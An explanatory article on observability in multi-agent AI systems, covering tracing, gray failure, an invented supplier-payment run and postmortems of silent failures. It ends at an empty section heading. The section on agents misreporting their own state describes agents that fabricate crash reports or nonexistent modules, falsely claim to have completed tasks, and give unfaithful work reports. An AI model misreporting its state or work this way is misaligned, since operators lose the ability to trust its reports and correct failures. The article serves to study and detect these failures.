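# Observability of multi-agent AI systems: how operators see failures within a run and across runs

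## What must an operator be able to see in a system of several AI agents?

Observability is how well people can work out what happened inside a system from the records it produces. In a multi-agent AI system, several programs that use language models share one task, often at night or at too large a scale for anyone to watch. Operators therefore depend on records to learn what each program did, where the work went wrong and what it changed. A mistaken payment or database edit remains after the program stops, whereas a wrong answer in a chat window usually has no effect beyond the screen.

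### Agents, runs and records

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a database query, a web search or a payment service. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives (its context), makes the tool calls the model asks for, stores state, and starts and stops the agents. The operator is the person or team responsible for the deployed system. A run, which some sources call a "session", is one execution from start to termination. A long task may take many runs. Delegation is the transfer of work from one agent to another within a run.

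State is the condition, at a given moment, of everything the agents can read or change, including the text in an agent's context, files, database rows and account balances. Some of it is held in the agent system's memory and is lost when the process stops. The rest remains after the run as residual state, which operators have to deal with.

These records are called telemetry, and the terms used to describe them predate agents. *Observability primer*, from OpenTelemetry, an open project that maintains common standards for telemetry, defines a log as a timestamped message and a metric as numeric data aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. A trace records the path of a single request through all the services that handle it, and each timed operation along that path is a span. For agents, the trace is the linked record of all operations in one run. A metric could give the number of payments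 per night, and a log line could show that one payment went out, but a trace is needed to connect that payment with the earlier step in which a different agent read the amount.

### Monitoring and observability

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the term observability in control theory in 1960 to describe how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. Software engineers later borrowed the term. In O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* (2022), Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda define a program as observable if engineers can explain any state it gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", without shipping new code first.

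Monitoring is narrower than observability. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, associates monitoring with predefined metrics and logs, and observability with exploring patterns that nobody defined in advance. A monitor might raise an alarm when more than 2% of payments fail, which works if somebody foresaw that failure and picked a sensible threshold. The alarm won't go off if every payment goes through but one has the wrong amount.

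Majors and her co-authors acknowledge that they sell observability tools, and they complain that other vendors use the two words as synonyms. The distinction has practical weight with agents, even if a sceptic could take it for marketing. An engineer who lacks a detail about a conventional program can often add a log line and reproduce the fault. A language model may take another path the second time, so a detail that the harness failed to record may be gone for good. The operator therefore has to decide what to record before knowing what will go wrong. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, concludes that later processing cannot faithfully recover evidence that the original logging left out.

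### Run 41, an invented example

In an invented example, a nightly job pays a company's suppliers. A coordinator agent hands out the work, a reader agent extracts the amount from each invoice, and a payment agent sends the money. Run 41 starts with 20 invoices, which the agents process one at a time, in order. Invoice 7 is for "€1.200,00", which is how people in much of continental Europe write twelve hundred euros, with a point after the thousands and a comma before the cents. The reader agent reads it as €1.20, and the payment agent pays that amount.

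At 02:14 the hosting platform kills the container, the isolated environment in which the job's software runs. By then the job has recorded 11 payments. The payment agent had begun a twelfth, but the run's own records don't show whether the money left the account. The harness reports "run complete", although eight invoices are untouched and a sandbox, a closed-off machine the job had rented, is still running and costing money.

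The operator who comes in the next morning has four questions. In run 41, each has a different answer, and the evidence for each is in a different place, even though the questions can sound alike.

| The operator's question | Answer for run 41 (invented) | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| What did each agent do? | The coordinator delegated 12 invoices. The reader extracted 12 amounts, one of them wrong. The payment agent made 11 payments and began a twelfth. | A trace that names the agent behind every operation |
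| When did the work go wrong? | At the reader's step on invoice 7, and separately at 02:14 | The invoice beside the reader's output; the hosting platform's log |
| What state did the run leave? | 11 recorded payments, one of them €1,198.80 short; one payment in doubt; 8 unpaid invoices; a running sandbox | The payment service's books; the list of rented machines |
| What must the next run know? | Do not repeat the 11 payments; make up the shortfall on invoice 7; check invoice 12 with the payment service before paying it; pay invoices 13 to 20; stop the sandbox; read "1.200,00" as twelve hundred | Nowhere, until a person or the harness writes it down |

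Answering the question in one row does not answer the others. An operator who looks for the moment of failure, finds the interruption at 02:14 and looks no further will know why eight invoices went unpaid. But the misreading of invoice 7 is a separate fault, which would have cost the supplier the same sum without the interruption. A full inventory of what the run left would list the €1.20 payment but not explain it, so the next run would misread a similar invoice in the same way.

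An operator needs to distinguish what an agent did from the state it left, because the agent's closing message is easily mistaken for both. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this distinction in its engineering guidance on testing agents. It uses "transcript" for the trace of one attempt, meaning the complete record of outputs and tool calls, and "outcome" for the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

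Even a correct final state can hide damage. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment on this in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how people run and repair agent systems. They built 32 tasks in order processing, configuration management, incident recovery and data publication, and ran each three times, for 96 runs. In 72 of them they altered one decision so that, for instance, the agent chose the wrong customer order or skipped a policy check. Every update to an order left a permanent entry in an audit record. They scored the correctness of the final result separately from the safety of the operations along the way.

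Without intervention, 25% of the runs ended with the correct result and involved no unsafe operation. When the agent could repair its work after a final check had reported a failure, 99% of the runs ended with the correct result, but the share without an unsafe operation stayed at 50%. The agent could correct the final status, but it had already changed somebody else's order. When a detector watched the run and interrupted it after a suspicious step, the share without an unsafe operation rose to 87.5%.

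The researchers tested their detector on small workflows of their own with planted errors, and it caught all 72 faulty runs without a false alarm. Detectors can't be expected to do that well in a real deployment, so the improvement there probably won't be as large. The lesson about side effects should still apply, because it depends on the audit entry being permanent, not on how accurate the detector is. An operator who compares only the final state with the intended one will miss what happened earlier in the run.

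### Why a success code answers none of the questions

A status code is the short result that a program returns for one operation. On the web, code 200 means that the server handled the request successfully. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* describes the limits of such signals: a conventional monitoring tool can report a 200, and a logging platform for language models can add that the model produced 256 tokens (fragments of words), yet neither tells the operator whether *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026)

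's own criterion holds, namely that the agent's current behaviour is still reliable.

Even without agents, a system can be running and still not do what its users expect. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. Agents make this problem worse because more of the work consists of judgement. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that has to keep a patient's old appointment until a new one is certain, but cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. They also describe a reimbursement agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. In the first case all tool calls can return success, and in the second every span completes normally. Status codes do not reveal either fault, because the first is in the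 order of two permitted actions and the second is in the meaning of a category.

The same holds for run 41. A transfer of €1.20 is valid, so the payment service would not reject it. "Run complete" is true only in the sense that the run has ended. The message doesn't identify an agent or step, list the remaining work, or include anything the next run could use. The failure is silent if no other signal reaches a person in a form they can act on.

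### What several agents add

With one agent, an operator can read a single sequence of steps. Delegation splits that sequence across agents, and an error may surface in a different agent from the one that made it. Wang, Pei and colleagues show this with the log of a customer refund. A policy agent approves the refund but labels a field "reason", where the refund service expects "refund reason code". A third of a second later the service rejects the request, and the log records the error under the tool agent, which had only passed on what it received. An operator who searches for errors by agent would start with the wrong one. Run 41 is worse because the payment agent produces no error at all. If the reader passes on only a bare number, the payment agent never receives the notation that would have revealed the mistake.

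When agents share state, they can fail in ways that no single agent's log reveals. Suppose two payment agents work from one list of unpaid invoices. Both could look up invoice 15 before either has marked it as paid, and they would then pay the supplier twice. Each agent's log, read alone, would show a correct check followed by a correct payment. Agents working in parallel also mix their entries in one log, where timestamps show the order of events but not which event caused which.

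Wang, Pei and colleagues distinguish anomalies inside one agent, such as a faulty inference or a malformed tool call, from those that arise between agents, which include unclear roles, poor division of the task, too many messages, and wrong decisions about when to stop. For example, one agent may declare the work finished too early, or another may keep delegating to new subagents until it hits a limit. Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that such a problem may emerge somewhere other than in the agent that gets blamed for it, and they want analysts to examine handovers and dependencies as well as agents and steps.

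Many of these errors raise no exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot proceed. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) notes that failures in such systems "can be semantic rather than exceptional", meaning that the operation succeeds but its content is wrong. The agents' own reports are weak evidence that no such error occurred, because a language model may have written part of the system's record, whereas fixed rules generate the logs of conventional software. If the reader agent in run 41 had noted that it extracted all amounts without problems, the note would establish only that the agent wrote it.

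### Where current telemetry falls short

Wang, Pei and colleagues list 17 observability tools and add that many more exist, but they judge the field to be "still largely designed for monitoring". They find that the available metrics, logs and traces are often too unreliable, incomplete or lacking in meaning for operators to detect anomalies, let alone locate and repair them. They would like harnesses to save the agents' memory and environment periodically so that an operator can return to an earlier state.

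According to the survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues, existing approaches record local activity well, including model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and timing. They are less consistent in recording the links between agents, and fewer of them preserve an agent's stated reasons or the permissions under which it acted. Operators can therefore learn much more about what each agent did than about why the work went wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) cites a toolkit called AgentTelemetry for a similar list of what records must expose, which includes each agent's identity, every delegation, the actions of guardrails (checks that block forbidden steps), timing and status.

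In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured the shortfall using synthetic traces with planted errors. Five language models received only the fields that map directly onto two common tracing standards. They detected failures with scores of 99.5% or more but identified the step where the failure began in at most 0.5% of cases. Zhu and Pu chose those fields conservatively, so a team that also records the content of its agents' decisions can do better.

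## Why do so many agent failures raise no alarm?

Operators seldom open a trace unless an alarm or a complaint prompts them to, and many failed runs produce neither. Sometimes the monitoring tracks the wrong thing. In other cases, a language model turns an error message into a readable but false account of events, and the person who receives it has no reason to doubt it. Cloud engineers described the problem of monitoring the wrong thing years before operators ran language-model agents.

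### Gray failure in cloud systems

Many monitoring systems rely on a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, describes a system whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module keeps working. The error handler receives the heartbeats and treats the system as healthy, but a customer who sends a request finds it broken.

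They call this mismatch differential observability and use it to define gray failure. A system experiences gray failure when at least one application using it observes that it is unhealthy, but the system's own observer, the component that gathers evidence of failure, observes that it is healthy. The "application" can be a program, another system or a person. When both observe a problem, as after a crash, recovery begins. When only the observer does, it may be able to arrange a repair before users are affected. In a gray failure, the repair doesn't begin because the component that should trigger it hasn't detected a problem.

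In one Azure case, virtual machines had lost most of their network connectivity. The manager responsible for them received their heartbeats through a helper program on the same physical computer, which did not use the broken network, so it kept recording the machines as healthy until a customer complained. Many gray failures also grow over time, as a memory leak does. The system hides small faults at first, then users notice, and the detector fires only when the system collapses, which can be too late.

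Redundancy doesn't necessarily help when a component fails silently. In a data centre, core switches pass traffic between servers. The network routes around a switch that crashes, but it keeps using one that silently drops some packets. Suppose there are *n* core switches, and a request fans out to *m* servers, with each message taking a random switch. The probability that the request uses any given switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 10 servers, this is about 94%, so one faulty switch would expose nearly every request to packet loss. A coordinator agent that waits for many subagents is probably exposed in a similar way.

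Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one heartbeat, and sending test traffic that imitates applications. They accept that some gap will remain, since a cloud provider can't track how every customer uses its service. Seven years later, in a conference talk also titled *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed most of the major breakdowns they saw in cloud systems to such subtle faults.

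The invented run 41 fits the definition. The harness is the observer, which reports "run complete", and the underpaid supplier corresponds to the application.

### What a language model adds

In a gray failure, the detector lacks a signal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case that is worse for the recipient, in which a system turns an internal error into false output that is fluent and fits the context. Wu calls such a system "fail-plausible".

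The evidence comes from a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, designed and operates. It has run on a single Mac since March 2026 and reaches its user through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, summarise it with models from eight providers and send the user digests. Wu had protected it with 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of small pieces of code) and a daily audit that runs 827 further checks on the code, the configuration and the running system. The design is closer to a chain of jobs that pass text along than to a team of agents that delegate to one another, so it is an imperfect model of a multi-agent system. However, the handovers between its jobs are exposed to many of the same faults.

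Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents met Wu's conditions: each reached production, included a period when the system was failing while every automatic indicator stayed green, and ended with a full written postmortem. Wu counted at least 28 separate silent failures in these incidents, each with an error signal somewhere in the system.

The conditions exclude failures that a test caught in time and failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu also classified the incidents with Claude, and both had worked on the system. Claude had helped build it, co-written the postmortems, prepared the figures and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent reader repeated the classification. Wu has published the postmortems and the code, so outsiders can at least check the counts.

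Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept turning up in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirks | The code is correct, but the production machine behaves differently from the developer's | 1, plus 6 sub-events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at an invalid character, and the monitoring script died with it for 7 days |
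| B. Mistaken design assumptions | The code relies on a file layout or input format that production does not have | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for 5 days |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | One layer of software discards the error, or several layers strip away its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
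| D. Chained fabrication | A model turns polluted context into confident, false output | 4 | A digest about a platform crisis that did not exist |
| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | Somebody forgets a step of deployment, or a diagnostic tool cannot see and its empty result passes for normal | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The unit tests missed the class B fault because Wu's test files followed the same wrong layout as the code. In the class C example, a provider refused a request because daytime jobs had used up the free quota, and said so in its reply. One program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next did not read the body of that error, and the last kept only the error code and its standard phrase. The evening digest failed two days running, and the alert contained nothing to help the operator find the cause.

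In the 60-day failure, the Mac security rules that stopped the backup also blocked the tools used to diagnose it. The rules barred scheduled programs from an external disk, so the backup failed with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format and a loose connection. The blocked diagnostic tools returned nothing, which the harness recorded as "normal/empty". The operating system's log finally showed the refusals. Wu's tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

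### How a malformed character became a "platform crisis"

The best-documented fabrication began in a nightly job that looks for connections across about 290 notes. A model first extracts signals from the notes piece by piece, and a second call combines the signals.

1. Some text from the web contained a Unicode surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for one character and is invalid on its own.
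2. The program that was writing the request to the model failed when it reached that character, and left the request cut off in the middle.
3. The software that forwards requests rejected the fragment with an error 400, the code for a malformed request.
4. A logging function wrote this error to standard output, the channel for a program's results, when it should have used standard error, the channel for diagnostics. The calling script treated everything on standard output as extracted signals. The job's cache filled with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
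5. The combining model received these lines with an instruction to find signals that cut across fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", Hugging Face being a widely used site for sharing AI models.
6. The harness sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No detector raised an alarm, and every test passed. Wu suggests that the model chose a platform crisis because error codes usually appear in stories about platforms in trouble. This explanation is plausible, but Wu did not test it.

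The most important fix was a single redirection operator that sent the log messages to standard error, so they could no longer be mistaken for data. Wu also made the job clean up malformed characters and added instructions to the prompt not to invent information.

The remaining class D incidents were similar. In one, the harness saved a system alert in the chat history as if the assistant had said it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model answered with instructions to give a system program full access to the disk. In another, an evening digest used a list of research papers as background and announced that the user's own project had been released, with a version number from an internal changelog. In a third, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review and wrote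 in the status file that a model had produced the text.

From these cases Wu argues that fabrication is a fault of the system and not only of the model, which handled its input as it usually does. The argument holds for repairs, since an operator can fix a logging channel but can't retrain the model. But it slightly understates the model's role, because a model that had answered "these are error messages" would have broken the chain at step 5. After Wu added stricter prompts and labels for the reliability of each source, the targeted patterns, such as long causal chains and "therefore" claims, fell by 53 to 92% in one job. Those figures measure wording, and a digest can avoid such patterns and still be false.

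### How a note muted the assistant for 13 hours

No component was broken in one class E incident. After handling an alert, the agent wrote a note, "task complete", to a workspace file it called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the harness reserves for a control file. Whenever that file has any content, the harness prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention and to reply with a fixed code word if nothing does. The gateway, the program that passes messages to the user, removes the code word before delivery so that routine checks don't disturb anyone.

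These rules work well for routine checks. But once the agent's note had switched them on, the model answered every message from the user with the code word, and the gateway deleted each reply, so the user received nothing for 13 hours. Checks that the model was running, the gateway was up and the model was generating replies would all have passed. Only a check on the text that reached the user would have caught the fault.

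Wu fixed this by stopping the model's general file tools from writing to any file that has a special meaning for the harness. The harness now intercepts such a write and leaves a harmless placeholder.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's postmortems divide the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger is the outside event that starts the failure, such as the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, in that case the script that collected log messages as data. The concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing, such as a status file that always contains "ok" or a filter that holds back alerts at night.

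In the invented run 41, the trigger is the notation on invoice 7, the amplifier is the reader agent passing on a bare number, and the concealer is the message "run complete". If an engineer fixed only the reader's handling of commas and points, the amplifier and concealer would remain, and the next invoice with an odd date or currency would cause the same kind of trouble.

Wu also argues from experience that the outside world will always supply new triggers, while amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and belong to the system's builders. Every recurrence in the record followed a fix that had addressed only the trigger. In one example, Wu added a missing line of code to a script, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same omission into eight others. A safety mechanism then skipped the affected code in all eight without raising an error. Wu reports no recurrences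 for lessons that had been turned into automatic scans of the whole codebase, but the study was short and some of the 14 scans can't have been running for long.

Several problems combined to hide a total outage of the gateway. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A second program detected the outage but only wrote a warning to its log. The restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alert must never travel through the component whose failure it reports.

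### How long the silences lasted and who ended them

Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, although the gateway outage in the same account lasted only nine hours. The long-unnoticed failures came from places where no tests run, such as permissions, deployment steps and the monitoring of the monitors, rather than from complicated code. Wu estimates that such failures took ten to a hundred times as long to notice as to repair.

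A person reading the output as an ordinary user found roughly 70% of the failures, by noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis was missing. Wu concedes that this rough estimate may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu then set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without doing any coding, and this kept finding more failures than the automatic checks did. Unit tests found almost none of the failures because the sample includes only silent incidents, and a failure that a test catches never becomes one.

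Users have noticed failures first at much larger companies too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began to report worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first, the company's staff could hardly tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs. A large provider has far more users to notice failures than Wu's assistant has, but it also has to pick out the meaningful complaints from the rest.

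A system that works at night for people who rarely read its output has no such reader. Nobody looks through 20 payments the way a person reads a morning digest, so the 70% may not apply to a job like run 41. A supplier may well be the first person to notice a failure in that kind of job.

### Why the guards needed testing too

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught them. It could not have fully prevented any of them and would have given a partial early warning of 2. In 12 of the 15 cases, no check existed because nobody had thought of that kind of fault.

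The result was much better for recurrences. In 13 of the 15 cases, Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least half block the same kind of failure, though Wu operates the system and so is not an independent judge of its repairs. In a more direct test, Wu deliberately caused 16 kinds of damage, 10 of them copies of past incidents. The checks caught all 16, but only after an earlier round had exposed gaps and Wu had filled them. Wu describes an audit as a regression engine, meaning that it guards against known faults returning but does little to predict new ones.

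A check can raise an alarm only if it runs. The audit program read the code for each check from a particular field of a configuration file, but for 67 checks, Wu and Claude had put the code in a field with a different name. For months, the program found nothing in the expected field, executed an empty string and, because this produced no error, recorded a pass for each of those checks.

Wu discovered the problem through sabotage validation, which means breaking the system on purpose to see whether a new guard fires, then undoing the damage. One new guard did not fire, and investigating why led to the other empty checks. Sabotage validation also exposed guards that searched the code for a forbidden phrase and matched only their own copy of it. In a system that fails silently, a working guard and an empty one both show green in normal operation, so an operator can tell them apart only by causing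 the fault that the guard is supposed to catch.

Adding guards can cause new failures. To prevent forgotten deployment steps, Wu wrote a program that compares the intended list of scheduled jobs with the actual one and corrects any differences. A bug in the program created duplicate jobs three times, after which Wu restricted it to observing. A repair to the retry mechanism also caused about 20 scripts to stop silently halfway through. Wu now tries to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one and reports fewer incidents since, but says other changes may explain the drop.

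### When agents misreport their own state

Wu's cases mostly begin with a real error that the software garbles on its way to the user. An agent can also report an error that never happened. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) started from a test of a banking agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection to the model would be lost unless the agent handed over information. The agent replied with a fake Python crash report, complete with a memory address, and produced two more when the user persisted. When the user offered a one-time password, the agent carried on as normal.

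The three J.P. Morgan researchers think this happens when an agent's rules leave it no permitted answer. A bank might require its agent to help with every billing question but forbid it to open the billing records or explain its restrictions. To test the idea, they had a second language model play an increasingly frustrated customer, blocked the step the customer needed, and tightened the agent's instructions in stages. Over 360 turns at the four mildest levels, the agent invented no obstacles. It leaked information from its prompt, stepped out of its role or sent the customer elsewhere.

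After the researchers removed the billing data and forbade the agent to step out of its role, it began to describe a slow "hand-off" to a billing module that did not appear in its prompt. Such inventions appeared in six of eight 60-turn conversations. They made up 14 of 240 turns under these conditions and 71 of 240 under harsher ones, where the agent also could not take back earlier claims.

The researchers also supplied the correct balance partway through. The agent used it when it had not yet invented anything, used it only partly after one invention, and ignored it in all four trials with two or more. That would matter to an operator who hopes to correct a run by adding the missing facts, but each condition was tried only once.

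It is doubtful how far these results generalize. Rodríguez and colleagues tested one model and accept that newer ones may behave better. They call the inventions spontaneous, but earlier stages of their experiments had permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at made-up excuses. They also report that, at the harsher level, an invention was the only reply that broke no rule. The fake crash report never recurred under controlled conditions. The experiments show that a model can produce such reports under contradictory rules, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary service. When it does happen, the operator has a misleading clue as well as a failed task, and may spend hours looking for a timeout in a module that does not exist.

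Agents also falsely report success without such pressure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 recorded runs of a customer-service benchmark in which a program compares the final state of the database with the intended one. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming it had completed the task. The share was 45 to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani offers independent checking only as a hypothesis for the gap, because no other tasks allowed it and telecom had just 15 false claims. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim without checking it.

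In real software work, agents' false claims often appear alongside real progress. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. One agent from their wider collection sent off a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". An operator who checked only that the service responded or that the tests passed would have missed both errors.

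Operators can't treat a missing report as a sign that nothing went wrong, and missing reports can be a bigger problem than false ones. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), 23% of the 739 trials in which an agent damaged a database ended without a usable account of the damage. In most of those, the agent ran out of turns before it could report anything. When the agent did write a report, it missed or denied the change only 8% of the time. That is far below the 37% for coding agents, but the database study checked only whether the report named the damaged object, whereas Yang and colleagues checked every claim.

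When several agents work together, a false report can also change what the others do. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents sometimes redo one another's calculations but never verify one another's claims about the state of the environment. If one agent wrongly reports that it has no access to a resource, the others may accept this and not try to use it. The trace then shows several agents agreeing and no failed attempts, which looks like good evidence that the resource is unavailable, even though the agents are all relying on the same false report.

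A proposed standard, *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), addresses this by keeping an agent's report of its own status separate from other evidence. If the supervising software detects that an agent has crashed, that overrides the agent's report. If an agent reports that it is healthy but another agent's calls to it keep timing out, the server records the timeouts beside that report, and the display should highlight the conflict. An operator would then see both sides of the gap that Huang and colleagues described. In run 41, the standard would help with the interruption at 02:14 but not with invoice 7, where no agent's report conflicts with another's.

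## How is a record of what each agent did made?

In the invented run 41, the agents' own reports don't show the operator where the €1.20 came from. To show that, the harness has to record what the agents do as they work, usually with distributed tracing. Engineers developed this technique for web services in which one request passes through many programs, and Google published a description of its tracing system, Dapper, in 2010. A run with several agents has much the same structure, except that language models decide some of the steps.

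### Trace identifiers, spans and parents

When a run starts, the harness generates a trace identifier, a long random number that every operation in the run will carry. Each operation gets a record called a span, which has its own identifier, a name, a start and end time, a status, and attributes, which are named values such as the tool or the model used. Every span except the first, called the root, also stores the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Spans may arrive from several machines and in any order, so the software that collects them groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of operations.

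This works only if the caller passes the trace identifier and its own span identifier to the next agent along with the work, a step called context propagation. Web requests commonly use the W3C Trace Context format, which puts four fields in one header: a version number, the trace identifier (32 hexadecimal digits), the caller's span identifier (16 digits) and a set of flags. The receiving program opens a new span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the new span's parent.

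Inside a single process, the tracing library usually handles this. When one agent delegates to another through a message queue or a separate service, a developer often has to attach the identifiers to the message. The conventions described below also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, as Boyu Wang (2026) explains in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the AI gateway vendor TrueFoundry. The harness should carry the identifiers outside the text that the model reads and writes, because the model could drop or miscopy them.

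Suppose the coordinator in run 41 does not pass the context to the payment agent. The payment agent's tracing library finds no identifier and starts a new trace. Every span still arrives, and no error is reported. But an operator who opens the €1.20 payment sees only the payment agent's model call and the transfer, with no sign of the reader, and the coordinator's trace stops at the delegation. The operator could still match the two traces by their times, because run 41 handles one invoice at a time. If five such jobs ran in parallel, several traces would fit. In his talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns that one layer of software that doesn't follow the standard can break the chain for the whole trace.

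### The span tree of run 41

The tree below shows the invented run 41, with most invoices left out. A status of "ok" means the operation recorded no error. The notes after the arrows are explanations and do not appear in the trace.

```
RUN 41 (invented)                         start     end       status
invoke_workflow nightly-payments          02:00:00  02:14:03  ok    <- "run complete"
└─ invoke_agent coordinator               02:00:01  -         -
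   ├─ execute_tool rent_sandbox           02:00:04  02:00:10  ok    <- still rented
   ├─ [invoices 1 to 6]                   02:00:20  02:07:19  ok
   ├─ invoke_agent reader (invoice 7)     02:07:20  02:07:52  ok
   │  ├─ execute_tool open_invoice        02:07:21  02:07:23  ok
   │  └─ chat                             02:07:24  02:07:51  ok    <- misread amount
   ├─ invoke_agent payment (invoice 7)    02:07:54  02:08:28  ok
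   │  ├─ chat                             02:07:55  02:08:20  ok
   │  └─ execute_tool send_payment        02:08:21  02:08:27  ok    <- paid €1.20
   ├─ [invoices 8 to 11]                  02:08:30  02:13:09  ok
   ├─ invoke_agent reader (invoice 12)    02:13:10  02:13:40  ok
   └─ invoke_agent payment (invoice 12)   02:13:42  -         -
      ├─ chat                             02:13:43  02:13:57  ok
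      └─ execute_tool send_payment        02:13:58  -         -     <- money sent?
```

The operator can see which agent did what, in which order and for how long. The three spans without an end time show where the run stopped. The root span has an end time and the status "ok" because a part of the harness outside the container closed it when the container died.

The misread amount also has the status "ok", because no software compared the model's answer with the invoice. The parent pointers don't connect the error to the payment either, because they record what started an operation, not where its data came from. The payment agent's parent is the coordinator, but the figure came from the reader. OpenTelemetry lets developers record such connections by adding links between spans, but they have to program the links themselves.

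Other facts appear only as gaps in the record. The span for renting the sandbox ended once the machine was ready, so the operator has to notice that no later span records its return. Invoices 13 to 20 have no spans.

The open spans appear in this tree only because the developer chose to have the harness also write a record when an operation starts. Many tracing libraries send a span only after it has ended, and they send spans in batches. If the platform kills the process, the open spans are lost, along with any finished ones not yet sent. Without the start records, there would be no sign of the twelfth payment, and the spans under the coordinator would point to a parent missing from the trace.

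### A common vocabulary for agent traces

The span names in the tree come from conventions published by OpenTelemetry, the open standards project. Software can search and compare traces only if the same thing always has the same name, but Groves recounts that several companies invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024. If a tool emits one name and a dashboard is set up to read another, the dashboard shows zero without reporting an error.

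The registry page OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists nine operations. Five of them matter most for agents.

| Operation | What the span covers | In run 41 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| create_agent | The creation of an agent, usually at a remote service | Absent, because the harness runs its own agents |
| invoke_agent | One call to an agent, in the same process or elsewhere | Coordinator, reader and payment agent |
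| invoke_workflow | A whole workflow, such as a named group of agents | The nightly job |
| execute_tool | One use of a tool | Opening an invoice, sending a payment |
| chat | One call to a conversational model | Reading the amount from the invoice |

The invoke_workflow operation is a recent addition to the conventions, which Greptime (2026), a database vendor, dates to version 1.41. None of the nine operations is specifically for handing work from one agent to another, so a delegation normally appears as one invoke_agent span inside another.

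OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the names of the operation and the provider on every agent call. Software that follows the conventions must also add the agent's name, identifier and version when it has them, and an error type if the operation failed. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts, the reason the model stopped, and the exact model that answered. A request for "gpt-4" might go to "gpt-4-0613", so recording the exact model helps an operator comparing two runs see whether the version changed between them.

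The software records prompts, chat histories and system instructions only if somebody turns this on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data. The default protects people whose details pass through an agent, but it also leaves out much of the evidence. For invoice 7, the reader's span would contain the model's name, the number of tokens and the 27 seconds the call took, but not "€1.200,00" or "1.20".

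An operator can record some data and leave out the rest. The registry has separate attributes for a tool's arguments and results. These can be sensitive too, but in run 41 the amount and the invoice number would be enough to show the underpayment, and they reveal less than the full invoice.

Some products follow the conventions much more closely than others. In an informal ranking of about 15 products in May 2026, Groves rated Microsoft's Agent Framework, AWS Strands and Pydantic AI among the best. Spring AI used the right names but sent numbers as text, so a backend has to convert token counts before adding them up. OpenLIT came close to the standard but stored tool calls as attributes of the parent span. In a case like run 41, the payment would then have no start time, end time or status of its own. Groves works for a company that sells monitoring, and the products have probably changed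 since, but his advice to inspect the raw spans, whatever the vendor claims, still holds. He suggests Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool that checks attributes against the registry.

### Are the conventions stable?

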